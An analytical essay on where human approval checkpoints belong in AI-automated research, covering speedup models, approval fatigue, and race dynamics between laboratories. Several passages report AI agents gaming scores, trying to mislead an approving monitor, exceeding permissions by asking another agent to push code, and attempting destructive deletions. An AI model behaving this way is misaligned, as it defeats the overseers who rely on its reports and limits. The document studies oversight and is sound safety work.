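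Anthropic also tests its automated reviewers. A new reviewer starts in "shadow mode", in which it can only post comments for a person to approve. Staff then try to get malicious changes past it. Because they know how many errors they planted, they can calculate the share that the reviewer finds, but only for the kinds of error they think to plant. People also check a sample of the automated approvals, which covers some of the other kinds.

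Restricting a single agent's permissions was not enough in one incident at Anthropic. After a model upgrade, an agent that investigates faults and had no permission to change code asked another Claude agent on Slack to push a fix. A human review gate caught the request. Anthropic concluded that it should restrict what agents can reach, including other agents, rather than rely on the instructions it gives them.

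### Filling the wait with other projects

So far we have assumed that the project stays the same size and the agents try to finish it sooner. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, pointed out that people with a faster computer rarely use it to finish the same problem sooner. They give it a bigger problem, such as a more detailed simulation, and let it run for about as long as before.

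He was writing about a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. Serial steps made up 0.4% to 0.8% of three simulations there, so by Amdahl's law the machine should have been between about 110 and 200 times faster than a single processor. Its measured speedups were between 1,016 and 1,021, because the researchers had enlarged the simulations to suit the machine and the serial steps had not grown with them. Gustafson credits the resulting formula to his colleague E. Barsis:

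scaled speedup = N − (N − 1)s′

N is the number of processors, and s′ is the share of time that the parallel machine spends on serial steps. Amdahl's s is the share of time spent on those steps when a single processor does all the work. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* explains that it is a mistake to put the same number into both formulas. The formulas agree when each uses its own serial share. In the running example, the agents wait for eight days out of ten, so s′ is 80%. With workers 50 times faster, Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of 10.8x, the same as Amdahl's law gave from a serial fraction of 8/108.

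Gustafson changes the goal from finishing one project sooner to finishing more projects in the same time. Agents waiting for an answer on one project can work on another. In the blocking version of the running example, they work for a quarter of a day and then wait for a day, so rotating among five projects would keep them busy. They would finish five projects about every ten days, which is 500 days' worth of human work and the full 50x. Each project would still take ten days, and reviewers would have to make four decisions a day instead of fewer than one.

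The laboratory could also enlarge one project. If the same eight approvals covered 1,000 days of human work, the agents would work for 20 days and wait for eight, a 36x speedup. But the number of approvals would probably grow with the project, unlike Sandia's serial steps, which stayed the same as the simulations grew. If a project ten times as long needs ten times as many approvals, as Liang's model implies, the speedup falls back to 10x.

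### Research that has to happen in order

Running many projects at once helps little if the most important research has to be done in sequence, with each step depending on the one before. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, thinks much of alignment research is like this. He was arguing against people who defend their work on AI capabilities by saying it also helps alignment.

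In his simplified example, alignment takes 1,000 researcher-years. People can split 900 of them into five-year pieces and work on those in parallel. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people join in. If AI as capable as people is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it completes all 900 years of divisible work, because it leaves only 24 years for the 25-year pieces. The critical path is 25 years long, so no number of researchers could finish the work more than 40 times faster than one researcher alone.

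Soares expects that many people can closely observe existing AI systems in parallel, but that theoretical work is hard to divide. He thinks general relativity needed someone to go away for years and rebuild the basic concepts, and that several times in the history of mathematics and science, a new generation had to grow up with one set of ideas before it could see what was wrong with them. The total hours worked by many researchers are a poor guide to this kind of progress.

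He makes clear that his numbers are invented, and his examples are all human. Agents that think 50 times faster could do 25 years of serial thinking in six months, which adding more agents could not achieve. He also argues that scientists rarely give up the framework they learned first. A laboratory can start a new agent in minutes instead of waiting for a new generation of scientists, although an agent trained on the same literature may inherit the same framework.

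But if Soares is right about the chain, stopping for approvals would slow it greatly. With one-day blocking checkpoints spaced as in the running example, those 25 years would need 730 approvals, which would add two years of waiting to the six months of thinking. Giving the agents other projects while they wait would not make the chain finish sooner. Non-blocking review would help, but reviewers may be slowest to notice mistakes in theoretical work, and everything after a mistake would have to be discarded.

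The evidence so far fits both views. Anthropic gave a team of agents the problem of getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Soares would expect experiments with a clear score to be easy to divide among agents, so this result is weak evidence about whether theoretical work is.

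A safety researcher's essay, *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, shows how quickly the estimated speedup from AI agents can change within one project. The researcher was trying to break neural networks into understandable parts, and spent most of the time running small experiments and looking at the results. With better tools, many agents could run these experiments while people read an AI-selected list of results, for an estimated speedup of 3x to 5x. Two months later, the team had moved from toy models to real ones. Experiments took more than three hours instead of less than one, the results were harder to interpret, and deciding what to try next took more thought. The researcher cut the estimate to 1.5x to 2x.

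A fair test would give the same open theoretical problem to one agent for a long time and to many agents for a short time, with the same total computing power. If the many agents did as well, running projects in parallel could make up for slow approvals. If only the long run made progress, Soares would be right that sequential time is the scarce resource. Judging the answers would be difficult because theoretical work has no objective score, so researchers might have to wait to see which ideas later work relied on.

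Laboratories could also use their own records to trace which earlier results each accepted result needed, and find the longest chain of dependent results. If a project has 1,000 days of work and its longest chain takes 20 days, agents have plenty to do while they wait for reviews. If the longest chain takes 800 days, agents will spend most of their time waiting for the same few decisions.

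## What a checkpoint catches and where to place a few

A checkpoint can also save time. If a reviewer finds a flaw in a plan before the agents carry it out, the project doesn't lose the work that would have depended on it. Whether this saving covers the wait depends on four quantities:

- p is the chance that the step contains a serious flaw.
- d is the chance that the reviewer sees the flaw.
- R is the number of days of later work that the flaw would waste. (It stood for training time in an earlier formula.)
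- h is the delay per checkpoint, as before.

On average, the checkpoint saves p × d × R days, so it pays for itself if:

p × d × R > h

Suppose a team of people has a 5% chance of a flaw in its plan, a reviewer would spot the flaw 60% of the time, and a missed flaw would waste 40 days of work. A checkpoint would then save 1.2 days on average and take one day, for a net gain of only 0.2 days. If the reviewer also rejected one sound plan in ten, and each mistaken rejection took two days to sort out, nearly all of that gain would disappear.

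The agents in the running example can redo the whole 100-day project in two days, so no flaw in their plan can waste more than that. The same checkpoint then saves 0.06 days, or about an hour and a half, but still takes a day. Even a reviewer who never missed a flaw would save only 0.1 days.

Checkpoints are therefore much less useful for saving time when AI works fast. They can still save time if agents can't redo the work quickly or are usually wrong. A checkpoint before a 40-day training run saves as much time as it did for the human team, because the agents can't shorten the run. If a flaw would waste two days of the agents' work, a one-day checkpoint saves time on average only when p × d is above one half. If the reviewer spots 60% of flaws, at least 83% of plans would have to be flawed.

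The calculation also assumes that somebody eventually finds the flaw. If nobody does, the project loses no time at all. It finishes on schedule with a false result, and the damage comes later. To include such damage, let H be the number of days of delay that the laboratory would accept to prevent it:

p × d × (R + H) > h

With the same 5% and 60%, and two days of work at risk, a one-day checkpoint is worthwhile if the laboratory would give up about a month to avoid the harm. Faster agents don't reduce H. They can rerun an experiment in an hour, but they can't recover a dataset that has no backup or make confidential code secret again after publishing it.

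The faster agents work, the more research is lost with each day of waiting. A laboratory that measures delay by lost research will therefore accept more risk before it stops to ask for human approval, even though the harm would be just as bad.

### Approval fatigue

The 60% is an assumption, and a laboratory can easily make it worse by adding checkpoints.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews decades of research on people who supervise machines. People who approve many requests tend to stop examining them closely, which is called approval fatigue. People also tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. This is called automation bias, and it can affect even the first request. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

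To approve an agent's action properly, a reviewer has to know the subject, remember what the agent has already done and foresee what the action will lead to, often while trying to finish something else. This is hard, so people look for shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues describe a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

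Mitchell and colleagues also make the stronger claim that supervising agents erodes the skills supervision needs. They draw on Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that operators of automated systems get out of practice and are least ready to step in when it matters most. This is plausible for research, where a scientist who only approves experiments may gradually lose the ability to judge them. But their paper is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from quite different activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. The evidence for fatigue within a single session is much more direct.

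Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and in its manual mode it asks permission before it acts. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.)

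Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the reviewer in the human team's project caught 5% of flaws instead of 60%, the checkpoint would save 0.1 days instead of 1.2.

Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode, an AI system that approves or blocks each action in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053, including 800 that a person had approved. People refused only six that it let through, so also having a person click through requests would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89% to just under 90%.

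The experiment has limits. Anthropic published it to support replacing manual approval with its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects and risked nothing. Those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the drop. A dangerous command is also probably easier to recognise than a bad control group. Still, even if the true catch rate were three times as high, people would have missed more than half of the commands.

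Figures from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most requests are harmless, so even a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of them if one command in a hundred were dangerous. Neither figure therefore measures how often people approve requests without examining them.

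Many users turn the checkpoint off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans may have been sound but not what the user had in mind, so the 39% isn't a catch rate either. Still, the gap suggests that people engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones.

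### Twenty hurried checks or three careful ones

Suppose a laboratory running the 100-day project can accept three days of waiting, which gives a speedup of 20x. It could divide those days among 20 checkpoints with a delay of 3.6 hours each, or among three with a delay of one day each.

If every checkpoint covers a different part of the work, reviewers have only one chance to catch each flaw. Hurried reviewers who perform like Anthropic's testers would catch about 14 flaws in every 100. Careful reviewers who catch 60% of the flaws in the work they check would find 60 if their three checkpoints covered all the work, and 15 even if the checkpoints covered only a quarter of the flaws.

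The comparison changes if every review could catch the same flaw. With a 13.6% chance each time, 20 reviews would find it 95% of the time, and three reviews at 60% would find it 94% of the time. These figures assume that the reviews are independent. A tired reviewer who has approved a flawed assumption once will probably approve it again, especially if later requests depend on it.

Twenty hurried checks may therefore catch less than three careful ones, and three careful ones seem the better choice for most projects. The 60% figure is the weak point, because Anthropic didn't measure how much a careful reviewer catches. A long delay also doesn't guarantee careful reading, since a request can sit in a queue for 23 hours and then get a minute's attention.

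### Where people stood in real projects

In April 2026, Anthropic's agents closed 97% of the gap between a weak model and a stronger one without anyone having to approve individual experiments. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent five days proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings. The agents outscored two researchers who had spent a week tuning four existing methods.

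People did most of their work before the agents started. They picked a problem with a single numerical score, prepared the data and tried to remove shortcuts that would let an agent score well without solving the problem. They also gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. In early trials, the agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they couldn't run a small test before committing to a large one.

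The agents then cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and stopped using the weak model's advice.
- On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, when the task was to judge it without the correct labels.
- Some agents changed one answer at a time, watched whether the score rose and so worked out the correct labels.
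- One agent tried many random starting points, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next.

A careful checkpoint before the experiment would not have stopped this, since Wen and colleagues had already put a lot of effort into patching the loopholes they found, and the agents found others. Limiting how often an agent could request a score helped only when the limit was extremely tight, around ten requests in hundreds of hours. The researchers had to look at what the agents had done. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the company detected and disqualified the cheating entries, and it calls for people to inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers.

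The honest results also needed checking. The best method worked on new datasets, closing 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best closed 75% in mathematics but made coding worse. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading ideas, which had closed 78% of the original gap, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect the cause was their simple way of eliciting the model's judgments, and they tested only that one idea at full scale. Still, a reviewer who had approved the method based on its original score would have approved something that didn't yet work in production training.

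In August, Anthropic reported a larger experiment with an automatic check before every training run. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent described its method in a short paper before seeing any results. One AI monitor then read the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another compared the code with the paper. The scoring system accepted only approved methods, and changing the code cancelled the approval.

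This is a blocking check, but it isn't a checkpoint in the sense used here, because no person decides. Human review would have been far too slow. Each training run took about 30 minutes, and the agents typically tested 150 or more methods per fault, or about 30 per agent. If every method had waited a day for a person, each agent would have tested about two.

People chose the faults and built or selected the tests for them. On those tests, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. Their best methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults for which people had proposed ideas, though the comparison was uneven because the researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea produced no better results than letting them choose their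 own. For problems like these, approving the research direction may therefore add little, provided that someone has chosen good tests.

After each run, another monitor looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it had tried to mislead the AI system that approved proposals. None of the 39 was the method Anthropic reported for any fault. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its reasoning, but it warns that future models may not.

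In another test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours trying to fix the same ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The scores came from an automated auditing tool and covered only those ten faults, so they provide little evidence about whether the resulting model was safe in other ways, and someone would still have to decide whether to use it.

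### When there is no score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions whose answers no program could grade. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers, one about language model personas and one about detecting when a model's data have changed. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 in AI credits for each question, plus computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a major conference.

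They rejected both, with scores of two and one out of six. The agents had done all the engineering, including large literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they dropped the promising ideas after small, weak tests and ended up with negative results that the evidence didn't support.

The authors had written the questions, helped to set the budgets and graded the papers. During the runs, people intervened three times but did not approve any change of direction. They fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing.

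A checkpoint in the middle might have helped here. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five, with nearly all of its six days remaining. If an approach chosen so early had a 90% chance of failing, and a reviewer had a 60% chance of seeing why, a one-day checkpoint would have saved about three days on average. One of the authors observed in a progress report that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one," which is some evidence that a person would have noticed the problem.

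To save those three days, a human reviewer would probably have had to notice the problem and also suggest what to try instead, which is closer to directing the research than to approving it. The agents could request reviews from other AI systems, and those reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither went back to look for a better idea. If a person had only rejected the work, the agents might have responded the same way.

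The evidence is limited to two papers. The graders knew that AI had written them and had already answered the papers' questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, and they plan to test stronger models, which already exist. None of the runs had a human checkpoint in the middle, so the benefit of one is a guess.

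The three projects suggest that where human checkpoints belong depends on whether the work has a reliable score. If it does, agents can make hundreds of attempts unsupervised, and people are most useful in choosing the score beforehand and looking for cheating afterwards. Agents working without a reliable score may need a person's judgment early on, when they are about to abandon their best ideas.

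### A rule for placing checkpoints

A laboratory should have few blocking checkpoints, put them before steps that it can't undo, and give reviewers enough time to review carefully. It should also put them before steps that would take weeks to repeat, because fast agents don't reduce the time lost when such a step goes wrong.

The sycophancy project needed twelve approvals when a person had to approve everything. The rule reduces them to three:

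| Step | What a missed flaw would do | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Question, plans and test for sycophancy | Agents optimise the wrong thing | A person, once, before work starts |
| Pilot runs | Waste a few hours of computing | Software |
| Full training runs | Waste weeks of computing | A person, once for all the runs |
| Merging the code | Spread errors that the laboratory can usually reverse | Software first, then a person while work continues |
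| Result | Put a false finding into the next model | A person, before anyone uses it |

In the running example, twelve one-day approvals allow a 7x speedup, and three allow 20x. If the laboratory accepts 10x, each of the three can take more than two and a half days. That is enough time to read the logs, rerun an important experiment or try the method on new data, which is how Anthropic learned that its April result didn't carry over to a production model.

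The first checkpoint is worth including even though agents can easily redo a plan, because a bad test can make every later result look good. It also adds only one wait, and in a project without a reliable score, it lets reviewers correct agents whose early choices are likely to be wrong.

Anthropic's approach to coding agents partly follows the same rule. In auto mode, agents can read files and edit them within a project without approval, because users can inspect and reverse the edits. A classifier checks only actions that could do real damage. Anthropic found that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded what its user had authorised, and says the classifier is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

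According to Anthropic, the classifier also stopped an agent inside the company that had tried to shut down processes across about two thousand groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. Since a laboratory can't have a person examine every command to catch one like this, it can let software block such commands and send the rare deliberate deletion to a person.

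Mitchell and colleagues suggest several ways to make the remaining reviews more careful. A reviewer can write down an opinion before seeing the agent's recommendation, which guards against simply agreeing with it. The person who approves a result should not benefit from its acceptance. Laboratories can move reviewers to other work before they tire and test them with planted errors, as Anthropic does with its automated reviewers.

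A laboratory could plant errors to measure the share reviewers catch instead of assuming 60%, but it would need many errors for a precise estimate. If reviewers found 18 out of 30, the true rate could still be anywhere from roughly 40% to 75%. A laboratory with three checkpoints per project would have to run separate exercises to plant that many.

A drawback of having few checkpoints is that a reviewer who sees a project three times knows less about it than someone who worked on it every day, and may get out of practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. In a laboratory, this would mean paying the best scientists to do slowly what agents can do fast. The expense would be real, but probably small compared with that of twelve approvals per project.

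### Small errors that add up

The most serious objection to the rule is that it leaves most of the work unread. If each of 20 unreviewed steps has a 5% chance of a small error, nearly two-thirds of projects will contain at least one. Each error might be too minor to justify a checkpoint, but several together could make the conclusion wrong.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen in alignment research even if the AI systems aren't trying to deceive anyone. In its scenario, agents produce evidence about whether the next, more capable agent is safe. People or agents then combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment, which the laboratory uses to decide whether to deploy the new agent.

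Such an assessment can fail because some of the evidence is wrong or because someone combines sound evidence badly. Suppose that ten studies find a model safe and that each has a 10% chance of being mistaken. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are mistaken is one in ten billion. If they all rely on the same test and are mistaken only when that test is faulty, the chance is one in ten. A reviewer who approved each study separately could miss that they share a test.

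Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make this worse, because agents with the same training share mistakes and can produce far more studies than anyone could compare. Training them on human approval also removes only the errors that people notice. Agents may make some mistakes that reviewers aren't used to looking for. For example, an agent testing a model for scheming might give a file a name that reveals the test to the model, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do.

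In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this, because researchers might discover a mistake only after the laboratory has deployed a dangerous system. In the break-even condition, this means that H is enormous and nobody finds the flaw in time.

More blocking checkpoints would help with some of these errors, mainly the ordinary ones that a person would recognise on sight. A laboratory can catch many of those by checking random samples or using non-blocking review, and save the blocking checkpoint for just before the results leave the project.

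Adding checkpoints does little to catch errors that people are bad at recognising. If reviewers share a mistaken idea of what a test measures, d is close to zero for all of them, and a hundred checkpoints would catch little more than one would. Reviewers at the last checkpoint would do better to ask which findings depend on the same test, model or dataset, and to have someone repeat the most important ones by a different method. Anthropic avoided most of this difficulty in its August experiment by choosing faults that existing tests could measure.

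Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents will have to become reliable at the judgments people find hard to check. To train for this, they consider using easier tasks in the hope that the skill carries over, or breaking hard judgments into parts that people can assess. Neither method is ready, and the second still lacks a good way to combine evidence whose errors are related. Until one of them works, the final checkpoint before deployment is the most important one for a laboratory to keep, even though it is where a careful reviewer is most likely to be wrong.

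## The argument that competition will remove checkpoints

A laboratory can believe that a checkpoint prevents serious harm and still remove it, because its rivals have removed theirs. The argument that competition will lead laboratories to do this has four premises:

1. Checkpoints cost speed.
2. Speed wins something that laboratories want, such as customers, investment or a say in how AI develops.
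3. A laboratory that drops its checkpoints doesn't bear the full cost of what then goes wrong.
4. Nobody can make all the laboratories keep them.

The conclusion is that laboratories will drop their checkpoints, even those that would rather everybody kept them.

Suppose that two laboratories compete for a prize worth 100 points. If they work at equal speed, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 50 points. If only one drops its checkpoints, it is certain to win. Each laboratory that drops its checkpoints also causes an expected 60 points of harm, split equally between the two laboratories, through accidents that the checkpoints would have prevented.

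| | B keeps its checkpoints | B drops them |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its checkpoints | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets −30, B gets 70 |
| A drops them | A gets 70, B gets −30 | A gets −10, B gets −10 |

If B keeps its checkpoints, A gets 70 by dropping its own and 50 by keeping them. If B drops its checkpoints, A gets −10 by dropping its own and −30 by keeping them. A therefore does better by dropping them whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both drop them and get −10, when they could have had 50 each by keeping them. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to keep the checkpoints wouldn't solve it, because each laboratory would still gain by breaking its promise.

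Suppose a laboratory gains 50 points by dropping its checkpoints and causes 60 points of harm, of which it suffers only 30. These numbers are invented, but the comparison between a laboratory's gain and its own share of the harm applies generally.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety the competitors in such a race would give up. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

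Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, every team knows every other team's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team could win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then roughly the probability that its AI works. If it lets the leader win, the outcome is worth s(1 − e) to it. Cutting is better only if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can be no safer than Δ/e if it is to win. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the race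 ends in disaster nine times out of ten.

Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2, meaning that differences in capability can be up to twice as large as the advantage from dropping every precaution:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
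| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five raises the danger in every row. A team that will probably lose has little to fear from making its own victory riskier, and with more teams the leader is likely to have a smaller lead. More teams can reduce the danger when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

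The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. In their model, teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team has a reason to cut its precautions if it knows that it is weak, or that it leads but a rival is close. Knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity and the importance of capability are both low, but it can be more dangerous in other settings.

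AI laboratories know a good deal about each other's released models from benchmarks, but less about how fast their rivals do research. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, predicts that AI research will be automated almost entirely behind closed doors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that secrecy could reduce the danger slightly, but they point out that it can also make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

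In this model, a disaster is at least as bad for the team that causes it as for anyone else. Teams that are hostile enough to each other still take risks, so the race can be dangerous even if laboratories can't shift the harm onto other people.

The model leaves out a great deal. It assumes that each team chooses its safety level once, that only the winner's safety matters, that second place earns nothing, that no regulator exists, and that safety never helps a team to win. A reader in an online discussion of the paper, *AI arms race*, objected that developers may need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. This objection is serious for research checkpoints, because a reviewer who stops a flawed plan before a 40-day training run makes the laboratory both safer and faster. Competition gives the laboratory no reason to drop that review.

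### Selection without a decision

Checkpoints could also disappear without anyone weighing the costs and benefits. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection operates wherever things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread, and that AI development meets these conditions. In his hypothetical scenario, people check the output of AI systems carefully at first. After months or years in which nothing needs correcting, "oversight will be removed in the name of efficiency". In this scenario, companies and countries that resist this change lose out to those that don't, whatever their leaders think about safety.

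A similar process could happen inside one laboratory. Suppose half of its teams need eight approvals per project and the other half need three. In the running example, those teams work at 10x and 20x respectively, so the teams with three approvals finish twice as many projects. Each quarter, managers hand out chips and new projects in proportion to what each team finished. The teams with three approvals then have two-thirds of the resources after one quarter and 89% after three. Most of the laboratory's work now goes through fewer checkpoints, even though nobody has removed one.

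Something like this happened at the software company that told its engineers to double their merged pull requests. The target was for output, but the share of changes with a written comment from a person fell by almost half.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, gives an example from AI research. An AI system may help people develop AI that is more intelligent but happens to be harder to interpret. People will want to use the system, and they will have less control over what they build with it. Reviewers at the remaining checkpoints would then understand less of what they were approving.

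The selection argument is weaker when applied to whole companies. Only a few laboratories lead the field, and one of them can fall behind for reasons unrelated to checkpoints. Hendrycks expects many generations of AI to pass within minutes, but companies don't replace each other that quickly, though teams and working methods inside a laboratory can. Which teams grow also depends on what managers count. Teams that need few approvals grow if managers count finished projects, but careful teams may grow instead if managers subtract results that are later withdrawn.

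### How long a lead lasts

A laboratory that is ahead might seem able to afford checkpoints its rivals don't have. How long it can keep them depends on its lead, which is how far ahead it is in days of research at human pace. If the rival works faster, the gap shrinks every day by the difference between their speeds:

time until the rival catches up = lead / (rival's speed − leader's speed)

If a leader is 180 days of research ahead and works at 2x while its rival works at 2.5x, the gap closes by half a day of research per calendar day, and the lead lasts 360 days. If the leader works at 10x and the rival at 25x, the lead lasts 12 days.

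The 10x and 25x speeds come from the running example, with eight and two one-day approvals respectively. The next table keeps those two approval policies fixed and varies only the speed of the agents, which is the same at both laboratories.

| Speed of the agents | Leader, eight approvals | Rival, two approvals | How long a 180-day lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 2.1x | 2.4x | 605 days |
| 5x | 3.6x | 4.5x | 185 days |
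| 10x | 5.6x | 8.3x | 65 days |
| 50x | 10x | 25x | 12 days |
| 1,000x | 12x | 48x | 5 days |

A leader with slow agents could keep six extra approvals for more than a year and a half before losing its lead, but with agents working at 50x, the same approvals would use up the lead in less than two weeks. Competitive pressure to remove checkpoints therefore grows as AI gets faster, even if the laboratories become no more hostile and the prize no larger. If a leader with a 180-day lead stopped work altogether, a rival working at 25x would catch up in about a week.

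The formula takes the size of the lead as given, but whoever gets fast agents first can extend it. A leader that worked at 10x for 30 days while its rival was still at 2x would add 240 days of research to its lead, bringing it to 420 days. That lead would last 28 days against a rival at 25x. But the rival may need less research than the leader did, because it can copy the leader's published work or learn from its products.

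The rival's mistakes probably won't slow it down enough to keep the leader ahead. Skipping six approvals saves the rival six days per project, enough time for its agents to redo the whole project three times, although a spoiled training run could delay it by more than that.

### Where the argument could fail

Checkpoints may slow research too little to matter. If half of the running example consists of training that nobody can shorten, eight approvals reduce the speedup only from 2.0x to 1.7x. A laboratory with those approvals and a 180-day lead would stay ahead of a rival with none for almost two years. In the game between A and B, a laboratory gains from dropping the checkpoints only if doing so raises its chance of winning by more than 30 percentage points, and such a small difference in speed might not do that.

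This defence gets weaker as the other steps get faster. Non-blocking review of every stage adds only one day to the two-day project, but that slows the work from 50x to 33x. A rival without any review would still work at 50x and would close a 180-day lead, measured at 1x speed, in 11 days.

Being first may also matter less than laboratories think. If the winner in the game got 60 points and the loser 40, a laboratory that dropped its checkpoints would gain ten points and suffer 30 points of harm. Dropping them would benefit the laboratory only if the winner took more than 80 of the 100 points. Hyperdimensional describes two views of automated research. On the cautious view, each further improvement in AI takes far more computing power than the one before, which would let rivals stay close behind. On the optimistic view, there are still many easy ways to make AI more efficient, and automated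 research might change the technology altogether. An early lead would probably be worth much more in that case. But a widespread belief among laboratories that the first one wins everything would be enough to start the race, even if the belief were mistaken.

Being careful can also help a laboratory recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". This is one company's account of its own influence, and Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a "very real" race to the bottom. He also admits that a company has more influence when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s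 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that this makes the strategy a bad trade-off, because it encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices that he considers inadequate anyway.

Whether the harm falls on the laboratory that causes it depends on the kind of accident. If A bore all 60 points of the harm it caused, dropping its checkpoints while B kept its own would leave A with 40 points instead of 50, so A would keep its checkpoints. Some of the harm from a false result in the sycophancy project falls on the laboratory itself, because the result makes its own next model worse. Laboratories therefore have a selfish reason to keep some checkpoints.

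Companies have much less reason to keep checkpoints that mainly protect other people. In the game, A would prefer to keep its checkpoints only if it bore more than five-sixths of the harm it caused. Liability law can raise that share by making companies pay for the damage they do. Thezvi calls liability vital but thinks it isn't enough alone, because "the incentives do not line up". Amodei also wants regulation in addition to liability. But a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Anthropic was worth around $1.3 trillion shortly after it went public in November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. That would cover most accidents, but perhaps not the worst harms considered in Anthropic's own safety policy, such as those from weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

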